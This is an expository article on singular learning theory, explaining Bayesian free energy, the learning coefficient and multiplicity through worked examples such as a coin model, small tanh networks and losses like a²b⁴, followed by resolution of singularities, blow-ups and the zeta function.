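# Singular learning theory: the learning coefficient and why Bayesian posteriors favour degenerate solutions

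## Bayesian posteriors and singular models

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. These include neural networks, mixture models and most models with hidden variables. Classical large-sample statistics assumes that each parameter setting gives a different distribution and that enough data will identify one of them. When this assumption fails, a model's behaviour depends on the geometry of its best-fitting parameters, and a number called the learning coefficient replaces the parameter count in the classical formulas.

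Sumio Watanabe built the theory at the Tokyo Institute of Technology from the late 1990s. He proved an early version of the main theorem in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) and gave a fuller journal account in *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001). He later wrote two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues remarked that deep learning theorists had so far made little use of the theory.

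### Prior, posterior and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x | w), one for each setting w of its d parameters. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density that describes how plausible each setting is before any data are seen. The likelihood of w is the probability of the data under the model at w. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling the product so that it integrates to one, gives the posterior.

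Suppose w is the unknown chance that a coin lands heads, the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and ten tosses give seven heads in some particular order. The likelihood is w⁷(1 − w)³, and its average over the prior is 1/1320. Because the prior density is 1 everywhere, dividing the likelihood by this average gives the posterior density, which is 2.94 at w = 0.7, 1.29 at w = 0.5 and less than 0.01 at w = 0.2.

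The average, 1/1320, is the probability that the model as a whole assigned to these tosses before anyone chose a value of w. Minus its natural logarithm is the free energy, a name from statistical mechanics, where the same integral appears. Here the free energy is log 1320, or 7.19, and a lower value means that the model predicted the data better. Restricting the integral to one region of parameter space gives that region's free energy, which determines its share of the posterior. A region whose free energy is 2.3 lower than another's holds about ten times the posterior mass. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) starts from this local free energy to measure the complexity of a trained network.

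The empirical loss L_n(w) is the negative log-likelihood per example, averaged over the n examples, so the likelihood equals exp(−nL_n(w)). Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses for networks, both have this form. The expected loss L(w) is the negative log-likelihood per example averaged over the true distribution of the data. K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model at w. It equals L(w) minus the entropy of the true distribution, which is constant, and it is zero exactly where the model matches the true distribution. The optimal set is the set of parameters that minimise K.

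For a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.7, L(0.7) is 0.611 and L(0.5) is 0.693, so K(0.5) is 0.082. This difference is small for one toss, but likelihoods multiply across tosses. After 1,000 tosses with 700 heads, the likelihood of a fair coin is smaller than that of a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads by a factor of about e⁸².

### Why each parameter costs half a log n

The classical formula for the free energy holds for regular models, and the definition of a regular model needs the Fisher information matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is

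I(w)_ij = E[ ∂ log p(x | w)/∂w_i · ∂ log p(x | w)/∂w_j ],

where the average E runs over data from the model at w. The matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move: a small step v away from w produces a divergence of about ½ vᵀI(w)v. If the matrix is positive definite, every direction of movement changes the distribution at second order. For the coin it is a single number, 1/(w(1 − w)), which is 4.76 at w = 0.7.

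A model is regular if it is identifiable, meaning that different parameters always give different distributions, and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. Usage varies a little. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a single parameter regular or singular according to the matrix at that point, while Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) applies the terms to a model together with a true distribution. The second usage is helpful because a singular model can behave quite regularly when the true distribution lies in a well-behaved part of it.

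In a regular model that contains the truth, the optimal set is one point w₀, and near it nK(w) is close to (n/2)(w − w₀)ᵀI(w₀)(w − w₀). The posterior density falls off once this quantity passes 1, which happens at a distance of order n^(−1/2) in every direction. The posterior therefore occupies a ball of about that radius. The coin shows the shrinkage: the posterior's standard deviation is 0.13 after ten tosses, 0.045 after a hundred and 0.014 after a thousand, if 70% of them are heads each time. With d parameters the ball takes up a fraction of the prior of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that fraction is (d/2) log n. This gives

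free energy = nL_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n + a bounded term.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, derives the formula this way and interprets the second term as the penalty for not knowing w₀. Each parameter contributes ½ log n to the penalty because the data have to determine it to within n^(−1/2). The curvature of the loss and the prior density at w₀ affect only the bounded term.

The coin has one parameter, so its free energy should exceed the best achievable nL_n by about ½ log n:

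| Tosses | Heads | nL_n at the best w | Free energy | Difference | ½ log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6.11 | 7.19 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 70 | 61.09 | 63.26 | 2.17 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 610.86 | 614.18 | 3.32 | 3.45 |

The last two columns stay within 0.14 of each other while both grow.

In 1978 Gideon Schwarz turned the first two terms of the formula into the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to choose between models. He evaluated the loss at the best-fitting parameter instead of at w₀, which affects only the bounded term. Murfet and colleagues argue that using the BIC as a case against deep learning is a serious mathematical error, because its derivation is valid only for regular models and deep networks are not regular. The criterion would give a network with a million parameters and a million training examples a penalty of 6.9 million, or 6.9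 per example, which hardly any gain in fit could offset.

### How a network becomes singular

A network small enough to check by hand has one input x, two hidden units and the output

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x),

plus Gaussian noise. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its input weight b, applies the S-shaped function tanh, and contributes the result multiplied by its output weight a. Suppose the true function is 2 tanh(x), for which one unit would be enough.

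One way to fit it exactly is to set a₁ = 2, b₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. The second unit then contributes nothing, so its input weight b₂ can take any value without changing the output. The derivative of f with respect to b₂ is therefore zero, and the Fisher information matrix has a row of zeros. Another way is to make the units identical, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The output then depends only on the sum of the output weights, so a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 gives the same function as a₁ = 5, a₂ = −3. The derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are equal, so the matrix has two equal rows. In both cases its determinant is zero. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) covers both cases for tanh networks of any width, along with the related case of a unit whose input weight is zero.

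Each of these families of exact fits is a straight line in the four-dimensional parameter space, and the two lines cross where a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1. The optimal set is not a smooth curve at this crossing. Geometers call such a point a singularity, which gives the theory its name.

Redundancy alone does not produce this. Swapping the two hidden units leaves f unchanged, as does flipping the signs of both weights of one unit. If the true function needs two units with input weights of different sizes, these symmetries give eight separate copies of the solution, and the loss around each is quadratic in every direction. Compared with a single copy, eight equal copies lower the free energy by only a constant, log 8, and each parameter still adds ½ log n. The problem arises when exact fits form continuous sets, or when the loss around a fit is flatter than quadratic. In networks built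 from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, solutions always form continuous sets, because multiplying a unit's input weights by any positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Murfet and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

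### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

The (d/2) log n term comes from the Laplace approximation, which expands the log-likelihood to second order around the best parameter w₀, drops the higher-order terms, and integrates the rest as a Gaussian. The integral is (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of I(w₀). Liam Carroll, in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, goes through the calculation line by line and locates the failure at the Gaussian integral, where the formula divides by zero if the determinant is zero.

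The true integral is still finite. The error came from dropping the higher-order terms, which is harmless when the quadratic term controls the posterior's width in every direction. Along a degenerate direction the quadratic term vanishes, so something else sets the width. For a free weight such as b₂ above, the prior sets it, and the width does not shrink as data accumulate.

Carroll shows that leaving free parameters out of the count repairs the formula when K is a sum of squares in some of the parameters and the rest have no effect. This repair fails for the network whose input and output weights all equal 1. If one input weight rises by t and the other falls by t, the changes cancel to first order, so the output moves by an amount proportional to t² and K by an amount proportional to t⁴. This direction is not free, but it is much flatter than a quadratic one. A posterior under such a loss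 has width of order n^(−1/4), or roughly 0.1 after 10,000 examples, compared with about 0.01 for a quadratic direction. A whole-number count of parameters cannot account for such directions, so the next section uses volumes to define the learning coefficient λ, which can.

If the prior is positive on the optimal set, λ is at most d/2, so the BIC tends to penalize singular models too heavily. Rao, in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, measured the excess penalty in linear models whose free energy has an exact formula and found it to be (d/2 − λ) log n to leading order, as the theory predicts. This error grows with the amount of data and can reverse a choice between models, which *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives as the reason for correcting the BIC. The problem also arises outside neural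 networks. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, derive exact learning coefficients for factor analysis, a standard method that explains correlated measurements by a few hidden variables.

### What it means for singular solutions to dominate

The theory supports three statements about neighbourhoods of degenerate parameters, each under different conditions. People often summarise them by saying that singular solutions dominate the posterior, which is usually false if read literally. In the two-unit network, for example, the condition a₂ = 0 defines a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional space. The slice has zero volume, so under any prior with a density its posterior probability is exactly zero, however much data there is. A random draw from the posterior may have a very small a₂ but will not have a₂ = 0.

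The most basic comparison is between neighbourhoods within a single model at equal loss. Among parameters that all fit the truth exactly, the share of the posterior near the most degenerate ones grows with the number of examples, n. A neighbourhood's mass shrinks roughly like n to the power −λ, where λ is the learning coefficient computed in that neighbourhood alone. If two coefficients differ by ½, the ratio of the masses grows like the square root of n, which is 10 at a hundred examples and 1,000 at a million, times a constant that depends on the prior and the shape of the basins. This growth is slow, so the constant can outweigh it at small n. *Patterning* (2026) calls the effect internal model selection and attributes the principle to Watanabe. The principle is a theorem about the posterior, and Levine states that it does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the small-batch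 procedure that trains actual networks.

Neighbourhoods can also differ in loss. The free energy of a neighbourhood is roughly n times its lowest loss plus its own λ times log n. When n is small, a sufficiently degenerate neighbourhood can hold most of the posterior despite a slightly higher loss. The loss term grows faster than the λ term, so the neighbourhood with the lower loss eventually overtakes it. Watanabe's review describes this as a jump of the posterior from one neighbourhood to another as the sample grows, and counts it among the difficulties of singular models because it makes it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong. Two decades earlier, Watanabe had reported a related result in the *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants. He found that when the truth lies outside the model, suitable singularities become prominent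 as the number of samples increases.

If a singular and a regular model have the same number of parameters, d, and fit equally well, the singular one has the lower free energy whenever its λ is below d/2. Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* works this out for a two-unit tanh network when the true function is zero everywhere. The network has four parameters and a learning coefficient of 2/3, whereas a regular model with four parameters has a coefficient of 2. At n = 1,000 the penalties are 4.6 and 13.8, so the network gives the data a probability about 10,000 times higher, up to a constant factor. Watanabe concluded that hierarchical models are "better learning machines than regular ones", provided that the learner uses Bayesian estimation.

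The learning coefficient λ also depends on the prior and the true function. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, vanishes at singularities. Under it, λ is at least d/2, so the singular model loses its advantage over a regular one. If the true function needs both hidden units, with input weights of different sizes, the two-unit network is locally regular around each solution. Its coefficient then rises from 2/3 to 2, and the penalty is the full ½ log n per parameter.

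## Four small loss functions worked by hand

With n examples, the posterior concentrates in the region where K(w) is at most of order 1/n, so its mass near a perfect fit depends on the volume of that region. When K is a simple function of one or two parameters, a short integral gives this volume exactly.

### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, weighted by the prior. As ε goes to zero, it follows the law

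V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is the multiplicity. If m = 1 the logarithm drops out, and cutting ε by a factor of 100 cuts the volume by a factor of 100^λ. With a small λ the volume shrinks slowly, so a strict tolerance still leaves many acceptable parameters. Watanabe proved the law for a very general class of functions K with the help of a theorem from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, but the examples below need only elementary calculus.

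Lau and colleagues apply the same law inside a small ball around a single minimum, where the exponent is the local learning coefficient. The total volume is the sum of the volumes of the separate regions, and the volume of the region with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly. The coefficient of the whole parameter space is therefore the smallest local coefficient.

### Four areas

Levine introduces the learning coefficient with the functions w² and a²b², and Lau and colleagues illustrate it with a²+b² and a²b⁴. Here w ranges over [−1, 1] and (a, b) over the square [−1, 1]². The prior is uniform, so the prior probability V(ε) is a length divided by 2 for w², and an area divided by 4 for the other three functions.

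For K = w², the inequality w² ≤ ε holds when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

For K = a² + b², the condition describes a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Both functions are quadratic bowls, and λ is half the number of parameters, as in the classical formula.

For K = a²b², the condition is |ab| ≤ s, where s = √ε. By symmetry it is enough to find the area in the quarter where a and b are positive and multiply by four. When a is at most s, every b up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of s. When a is larger, b can only go up to s/a, which contributes the integral of s/a from s to 1, or s log(1/s). The total is

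V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm has a simple origin. The strip in which a lies between 0.1 and 0.2 is twice as wide as the strip between 0.05 and 0.1, but the allowed values of b reach only half as far, so the two strips contribute the same area. Every doubling of a between s and 1 adds this amount again, and the number of doublings grows like log(1/s).

For K = a²b⁴, the condition is |a|b² ≤ s. In the positive quarter, every a qualifies when b is at most √s, which contributes √s. For larger b, a can go up to s/b², and the integral of s/b² from √s to 1 is √s − s. Adding the two parts and multiplying by four gives

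V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε.

The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. There is no logarithm because the strips no longer contribute equally. Each doubling of b halves a strip's area, so the strips with the smallest b supply most of the total.

| K | V(ε) | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√ε | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a² + b² | πε | 0.000314 | 0.0000000314 | 1 | 1 |
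| a²b² | 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 0.224 | 0.00408 | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 0.76 | 0.0796 | 1/4 | 1 |

The last three functions each have two parameters, but at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the acceptable area for a²b⁴ is about 2.5 million times that for a² + b².

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) tests for regularity using the Hessian of the loss, its matrix of second derivatives, instead of the Fisher information matrix. By this test, w² and a² + b² are regular. The other two losses are singular because they are zero along both axes and their Hessians have determinant zero at every point on them.

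### A network whose loss is a²b²

A loss of the form a²b² arises in one of the smallest possible neural networks. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, recall an example from Watanabe's 2018 textbook, in which the model is

y = a tanh(bx) + Gaussian noise of variance 1,

the inputs x are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true function is zero. For Gaussian noise of this variance, K is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the true function. It can be written as

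K(a, b) = ½ a²b² K₀(b), where K₀(b) = ∫₀¹ (tanh(bx)/b)² dx.

The factor K₀(b) falls only from 1/3 at b = 0 to 0.238 at b = ±1, so K lies between 0.119 a²b² and 0.167 a²b². The set where K ≤ ε therefore contains the set where a²b² ≤ 6ε and lies inside the set where a²b² ≤ 8.4ε. The areas of these two bounding sets shrink like √ε log(1/ε), so the area of the set where K ≤ ε does too. Hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2 for the network as well. Wei and Lau reach the same values by replacing the coordinate a with √(K₀/2)·a, which turns K into an exact product of two squares.

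On each axis, either the input weight or the output weight is zero, so the hidden unit contributes nothing to the network's output. At the origin, both weights are zero.

Wei and Lau also plot posteriors for this model from simulated data. Even when the true a and b are both nonzero, so that the optimal set contains no crossing, the posterior is still far from Gaussian at 5,000 examples. This is probably because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so the data determine the product ab fairly well but the separate weights much less well.

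The same expression appears in networks with more units than they need. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a network of four tanh units when the true function is tanh(x). If one unit reproduces the true function, the remaining error is a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x) + a₃ tanh(b₃x), a sum of three one-unit models. If there is only one spare unit and the useful unit is fixed at its correct weights, the loss is exactly the K(a, b) above.

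### From volume to free energy

The volume law leads directly to the free energy if one ignores sampling noise. Suppose that the n examples behaved exactly like their average, so that nL_n(w) exceeded its minimum by nK(w). Real data fluctuate around this average, and the general theorem in the next section deals with the fluctuations. Without them, the posterior mass depends on the integral

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw.

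Any exponential of this kind equals an integral over errors larger than K(w):

exp(−nK(w)) = n ∫ exp(−nε) dε, with ε running from K(w) to infinity.

Substitute this into Z(n) and integrate over w first. For a fixed ε, the parameters that contribute are those with K(w) ≤ ε, and their total volume is V(ε). Therefore

Z(n) = n ∫₀^∞ exp(−nε) V(ε) dε.

The integral on the right is the Laplace transform of the volume. Setting ε = t/n turns the formula into

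Z(n) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) V(t/n) dt.

The factor exp(−t) removes large values of t, so only errors of order 1/n matter, and for large n the volume law applies to them. It gives V(t/n) ≈ c t^λ n^(−λ) (log n − log t)^(m−1). For large n, log t is negligible beside log n. What remains of the integral over t is ∫ t^λ exp(−t) dt, a fixed number that mathematicians write as Γ(λ + 1). So

Z(n) ≈ c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

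and minus the logarithm of this is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log(c Γ(λ + 1)).

For K = w² the constants are c = 2 and Γ(3/2) = √π/2, and the formula returns the familiar Gaussian integral √(π/n).

An informal online post, *A short 'derivation' of Watanabe's Free Energy Formula*, reaches the same expression for a product of even powers in any number of parameters, using a Laplace transform followed by a Mellin transform. For such a product under a uniform prior, λ is one divided by the largest power, and m is the number of parameters with that power. The signs are easy to get wrong. The post's signs were corrected after a reader's comment, and Wei and Lau print the log log n term with a plus. It should have a minus, because a higher multiplicity means more volume, which lowers the free energy.

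For all four functions, the exact volumes give the free energy to high accuracy at moderate n. The values below include the uniform prior:

| K | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2.42 | 4.73 | 7.03 |
| a² + b² | 4.85 | 9.45 | 14.06 |
| a²b² | 1.23 | 3.01 | 4.96 |
| a²b⁴ | 0.72 | 1.76 | 2.87 |

From one column to the next, log n grows by 4.61. Over the last step, the free energy grows by half that amount for w² and by the full amount for a² + b², as expected from their learning coefficients. For a²b⁴ it grows by 0.24 times the increase in log n, close to the predicted 1/4. For a²b² the ratio is only 0.43, still far from its limiting value λ = 1/2, because the log log n term slows the growth even at a million examples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and develops bounds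 for finite n instead.

The row for a² + b² is exactly twice the row for w². The exponential of a sum is a product, so the integral over a and b factors into two integrals, and their free energies add. Learning coefficients therefore add whenever K is a sum of terms that share no parameters.

In the two-unit tanh network from the previous section, the terms do interact. If the true function is zero and each unit contributed separately to the loss, the coefficient would be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, but it is actually 2/3. The two units can have nonzero outputs that cancel each other, for instance when b₁ = b₂ and a₁ = −a₂. These additional exact fits increase the volume near the optimal set.

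### How the mass moves when every fit is perfect

The function K = a²b⁴ is zero on both axes, so all points on them fit equally well, but the posterior favours the line b = 0. Near a point on that line with a = a₀ ≠ 0, K is approximately a₀²b⁴. This is quartic in b, so the local coefficient is 1/4. Near a point on the line a = 0 with b = b₀ ≠ 0, K is approximately b₀⁴a². This is quadratic in a, so the local coefficient is 1/2. The coefficients differ by 1/4, so the odds in favour of b = 0 grow like n^(1/4).

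We can quantify this by comparing two regions that avoid the crossing. One covers |b| ≤ ½ with |a| between ½ and 1, so it surrounds part of the line b = 0. The other swaps a and b. Each has area 1, a quarter of the square, so the prior odds are even. After n examples, the odds are about 0.60 n^(1/4) in favour of the region around b = 0, provided n is at least several thousand.

The origin, where the two lines cross, has the same local coefficient as the rest of the line b = 0 (1/4, with multiplicity 1), so the posterior does not collapse onto it as the sample size grows. The posterior density along the line is proportional to |a|^(−1/2), so it is highest near the origin, but in the limit half of the mass still lies beyond |a| = 1/4.

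For a²b², by contrast, both lines have coefficient 1/2, so neither gains mass relative to the other. The density along each line is proportional to one over the distance from the origin. The integral of 1/|a| diverges at zero, so the mass near the crossing keeps growing relative to the mass elsewhere, though only like log n. The last column of the next table compares the square |a| ≤ ½, |b| ≤ ½ around the crossing with the same region around b = 0 as before. These two regions also have equal area.

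| n | a²b⁴: odds for b = 0 over a = 0 | a²b²: odds for the crossing over b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 9.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 60 | 12.7 |

At ten thousand examples, a difference in λ and a difference in m have effects of the same size. After that, each hundredfold increase in data multiplies the odds by about 3.2 for a difference in λ, but adds about 3.3 to them for a difference in m. In the one-unit network, the posterior therefore puts more probability on both weights being near zero than on just one being near zero, but this advantage grows slowly with more data.

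Wei and Lau treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters. For a²b², this is 1 at the origin, where the two lines of minima cross, and also 1 elsewhere on the lines. Only the multiplicity differs, rising from 1 to 2 at the origin. A common informal picture overstates the effect of a crossing. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse describes a valley of equal loss as removing one effective dimension, and a point where two valleys intersect as removing two. This would leave a²b² with no effective dimensions at the origin, so the volume of near-optimal parameters would not shrink as the loss tolerance falls, but the exact area does shrink.

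### Bits per halving

The learning coefficient can also be read in terms of information. Each bit of a description can halve the volume of parameter space still under consideration, so the number of bits needed to specify parameters with error below ε is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the space that meets that limit. Lau and colleagues take this measure from the literature on minimum description length, where Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used it in 1997 to quantify the complexity of trained networks.

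At ε = 10⁻⁸, specifying a parameter within tolerance takes 26.9 bits for a² + b², 13.3 for w², 9.9 for a²b² and 5.7 for a²b⁴. These totals depend on the tolerance, which is arbitrary, so Lau and colleagues look at how the total changes with the tolerance. When the error is already small, halving it takes approximately λ more bits. For w², halving the error narrows the allowed interval by a factor of √2, which takes half a bit. For a²b⁴, one more bit is enough to halve the error about four times.

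The condition that the error is already small matters most when m is above 1. For a²b², halving an error of 10⁻⁴ takes 0.41 bits and halving an error of 10⁻⁸ takes 0.45, so the number of bits approaches 0.5 slowly as the error shrinks.

This reading agrees with the free energy formula. The posterior's tolerance is of order 1/n, so doubling the number of examples halves the tolerance and raises the penalty λ log n by λ log 2, which is λ bits.

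### Exponent and curvature

Researchers have long tried to measure a trained network's simplicity by the flatness of the loss around it, usually using the Hessian. For a quadratic bowl, V(ε) = c ε^(d/2), and curvature affects only c. In the one-parameter case K = 100w², the interval where K ≤ ε has length 0.2√ε, a tenth of the length for w². Locating w in that interval takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more bits than for w² at every ε, but halving ε adds half a bit in both cases. A difference in curvature therefore changes the free energy by a fixed amount, whereas a difference in λ changes it by an amount that grows with log n.

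Quadratic bowls with the same number of parameters all have the same exponent, so only curvature distinguishes them. Curvature is usually measured by the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. Lau and colleagues point out that this measure is ill-defined for neural networks, and *learning coefficient estimation the details*, a practical guide, calls it a bad idea whenever the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. At every perfect fit of a²b² and of a²b⁴, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the measure cannot distinguish a fit with learning coefficient 1/2 from one with 1/4.

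The rank of the Hessian, which counts the quadratic directions, is more informative. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* shows that with d parameters and rank r, the local coefficient λ lies between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4. Each quadratic direction contributes 1/2. In the other directions the loss has no quadratic part, and it cannot have a cubic part either, because a cubic would take it below its minimum on one side. It therefore rises no faster than a fourth power, so each of these directions contributes at most 1/4. The post's first version had a 3 in place of the 4, and the author tightened the bound in August 2024 after Dmitry Vaintrob noticed the improvement. At the origin, a²b² and a²b⁴ both have rank 0, so the bounds allow anything from 0 to 1/2. Their actual coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4 because their higher-order terms differ.

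Curvature also depends on the units of the parameters. Setting w = 10u turns w² into 100u², which multiplies the curvature by 100 without changing the model. The exponent stays at 1/2. Lau and colleagues prove that the local learning coefficient is the same under any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse. Near a given point, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which can alter c but not λ or m.

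With finite data, though, the constant can matter more than the exponent. For example, the loss might be w²/10,000 around one minimum and w⁴ around another, equally good one. The quadratic has the larger exponent, but it is so shallow that the whole interval from −1 to 1 is within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, compared with only a tenth of that length for the quartic. The two lengths are equal at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. A posterior over both minima would favour the quadratic one until there were about 90 million examples.

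## The general theorem and the free energy formula

When a loss is a product of even powers, such as a²b⁴, its exponents give the learning coefficient directly. Most losses do not have this form, but Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can give it to a very large class of them, a result called the resolution of singularities. Watanabe's derivation of the free energy formula depends on this theorem to find the volume of the near-optimal parameters and to control the effect of noise in the data.

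### Turning a loss into a product of powers

Hironaka's theorem applies if K is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. It guarantees new coordinates u = (u₁, …, u_d) and a map w = g(u) back to the old ones such that

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d).

A change of variables also multiplies the integrand by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much g stretches volume near u. This factor is a positive smooth function times another product of powers, |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d). The k_j and h_j are whole numbers, and some may be zero. If the prior vanishes at an optimal parameter, the exponents of its powers are added to the h_j.

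Usually no single coordinate system covers the whole space, so the theorem uses several overlapping ones, called charts, each with its own exponents. The map g matches new points to old ones one to one away from the optimal set, but on that set it can collapse a whole curve to a single point.

In one coordinate, the condition u^(2k) ≤ ε means that |u| is at most ε^(1/(2k)). The volume of this interval, weighted by |u|^h, is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). The coordinate with the smallest exponent shrinks most slowly and so determines the volume law:

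λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

over every chart and every coordinate with k_j above zero. The multiplicity m is the number of coordinates that attain this minimum in one chart, taken from the chart where that number is largest. For a²b⁴ the original coordinates already work, with both h_j equal to zero. The candidates are 1/2 from a and 1/4 from b, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1, as before.

### Blow-ups

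The basic step in a resolution is a blow-up, and a² + b² needs only one. Set a = u and b = uv, so that v = b/a is the slope of the line from the origin to (a, b). Then

K = u² + u²v² = u²(1 + v²),

and the Jacobian is |u|. The factor 1 + v² lies between 1 and 2 when |v| ≤ 1, so it cannot affect the exponent. This leaves u² with k = 1 and h = 1, and (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The chart covers the part of the plane where |b| ≤ |a|. A second chart, with a = uv and b = u, covers the rest and has the same exponents. So λ = 1 and m = 1, in agreement with the area of the disc.

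Every point on the line u = 0 maps to the origin, so the blow-up has replaced one point with the set of directions in which a path can leave it. The Jacobian corrects for this. Without it, the exponent would be 1/2, as if the minimum were a line.

The function (a² − b³)² needs more work. It is zero along the curve a² = b³, which comes to a sharp point called a cusp at the origin. Three blow-ups in succession resolve it, and in the decisive chart they combine into a = u³v and b = u²v. Substituting gives

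a² − b³ = u⁶v²(1 − v), so K = u¹²v⁴(1 − v)²,

with Jacobian u⁴|v|. The candidates are 5/12 from u, 1/2 from v, and 1/2 from 1 − v, which serves as a coordinate near v = 1. No other chart gives anything below 5/12, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1.

A rectangle around the cusp confirms the exponent. If |a| is of order ε^(1/4) and |b| is of order ε^(1/6), then a² and b³ are both of order √ε and K is of order ε. The rectangle's area is of order ε^(1/4 + 1/6) = ε^(5/12).

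Elsewhere on the curve the loss is flat in one direction and quadratic in the other, so the local coefficient is 1/2. The singular point has a smaller coefficient, unlike the crossing in a²b², so the posterior concentrates on it. But the odds favouring it grow only like n^(1/12), so a millionfold increase in data multiplies them by about 3.2.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* resolves the loss of a small neural network with three parameters, K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, in four charts. In the third, a and b stay as they are and c = ab(bc₃ − 1). Then ab + c = ab²c₃, and K becomes a²b⁴(1 + c₃²). The exponents in all four charts are:

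| Chart | K, up to a positive factor | Jacobian, up to sign | Smallest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁² | c₁ | 1 |
| 2 | a₂²c₂² | a₂c₂ | 1 |
| 3 | a₃²b₃⁴ | a₃b₃² | 3/4 |
| 4 | a₄²b₄²c₄⁴ | a₄b₄c₄² | 3/4 |

The network therefore has λ = 3/4 and m = 1, whereas a regular model with three parameters has λ = 3/2.

Shortcuts often make a full resolution unnecessary. Two losses have the same λ and m if their ratio stays between two positive constants. If a loss is a sum of r terms that share no parameters, its λ is the sum of their coefficients, and its m is the sum of their multiplicities minus (r − 1). Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, apply these rules to a statistical model of test answers. For one test-taker with an even chance of getting each of M questions right, K is comparable to a sum of M terms of the form a²b².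 Each term has coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2, so λ = M/2 and m = 2M − (M − 1) = M + 1.

### The zeta function

The definition of λ as a minimum over charts raises a question, because one loss has many resolutions and they might give different answers. The zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

settles this, because its definition does not involve a resolution. For positive z the integral is finite. When z is negative, K^z becomes very large near the optimal set, and the integral stays finite only if there is little volume there. The value of z at which it first becomes infinite therefore measures how much volume lies close to the optimum.

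For K = w² with a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the integral is 1/(2z + 1), which is infinite at z = −1/2. Such a point is a pole, and its order is the power to which the vanishing factor appears in the denominator. For a²b² the integral factors into 1/(2z + 1)², so the pole at −1/2 has order 2. For a²b⁴ it is

ζ(z) = 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)),

with poles at −1/2 and −1/4. In all three cases the largest pole is −λ and its order is m.

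The same calculation works in any chart. Up to positive factors, each coordinate contributes the integral of u^(2kz + h) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2kz + h + 1), with a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The chart's largest pole is at minus the smallest ratio (h + 1)/(2k), and its order is the number of coordinates that share that smallest ratio. The leading poles from different charts cannot cancel because every contribution is positive.

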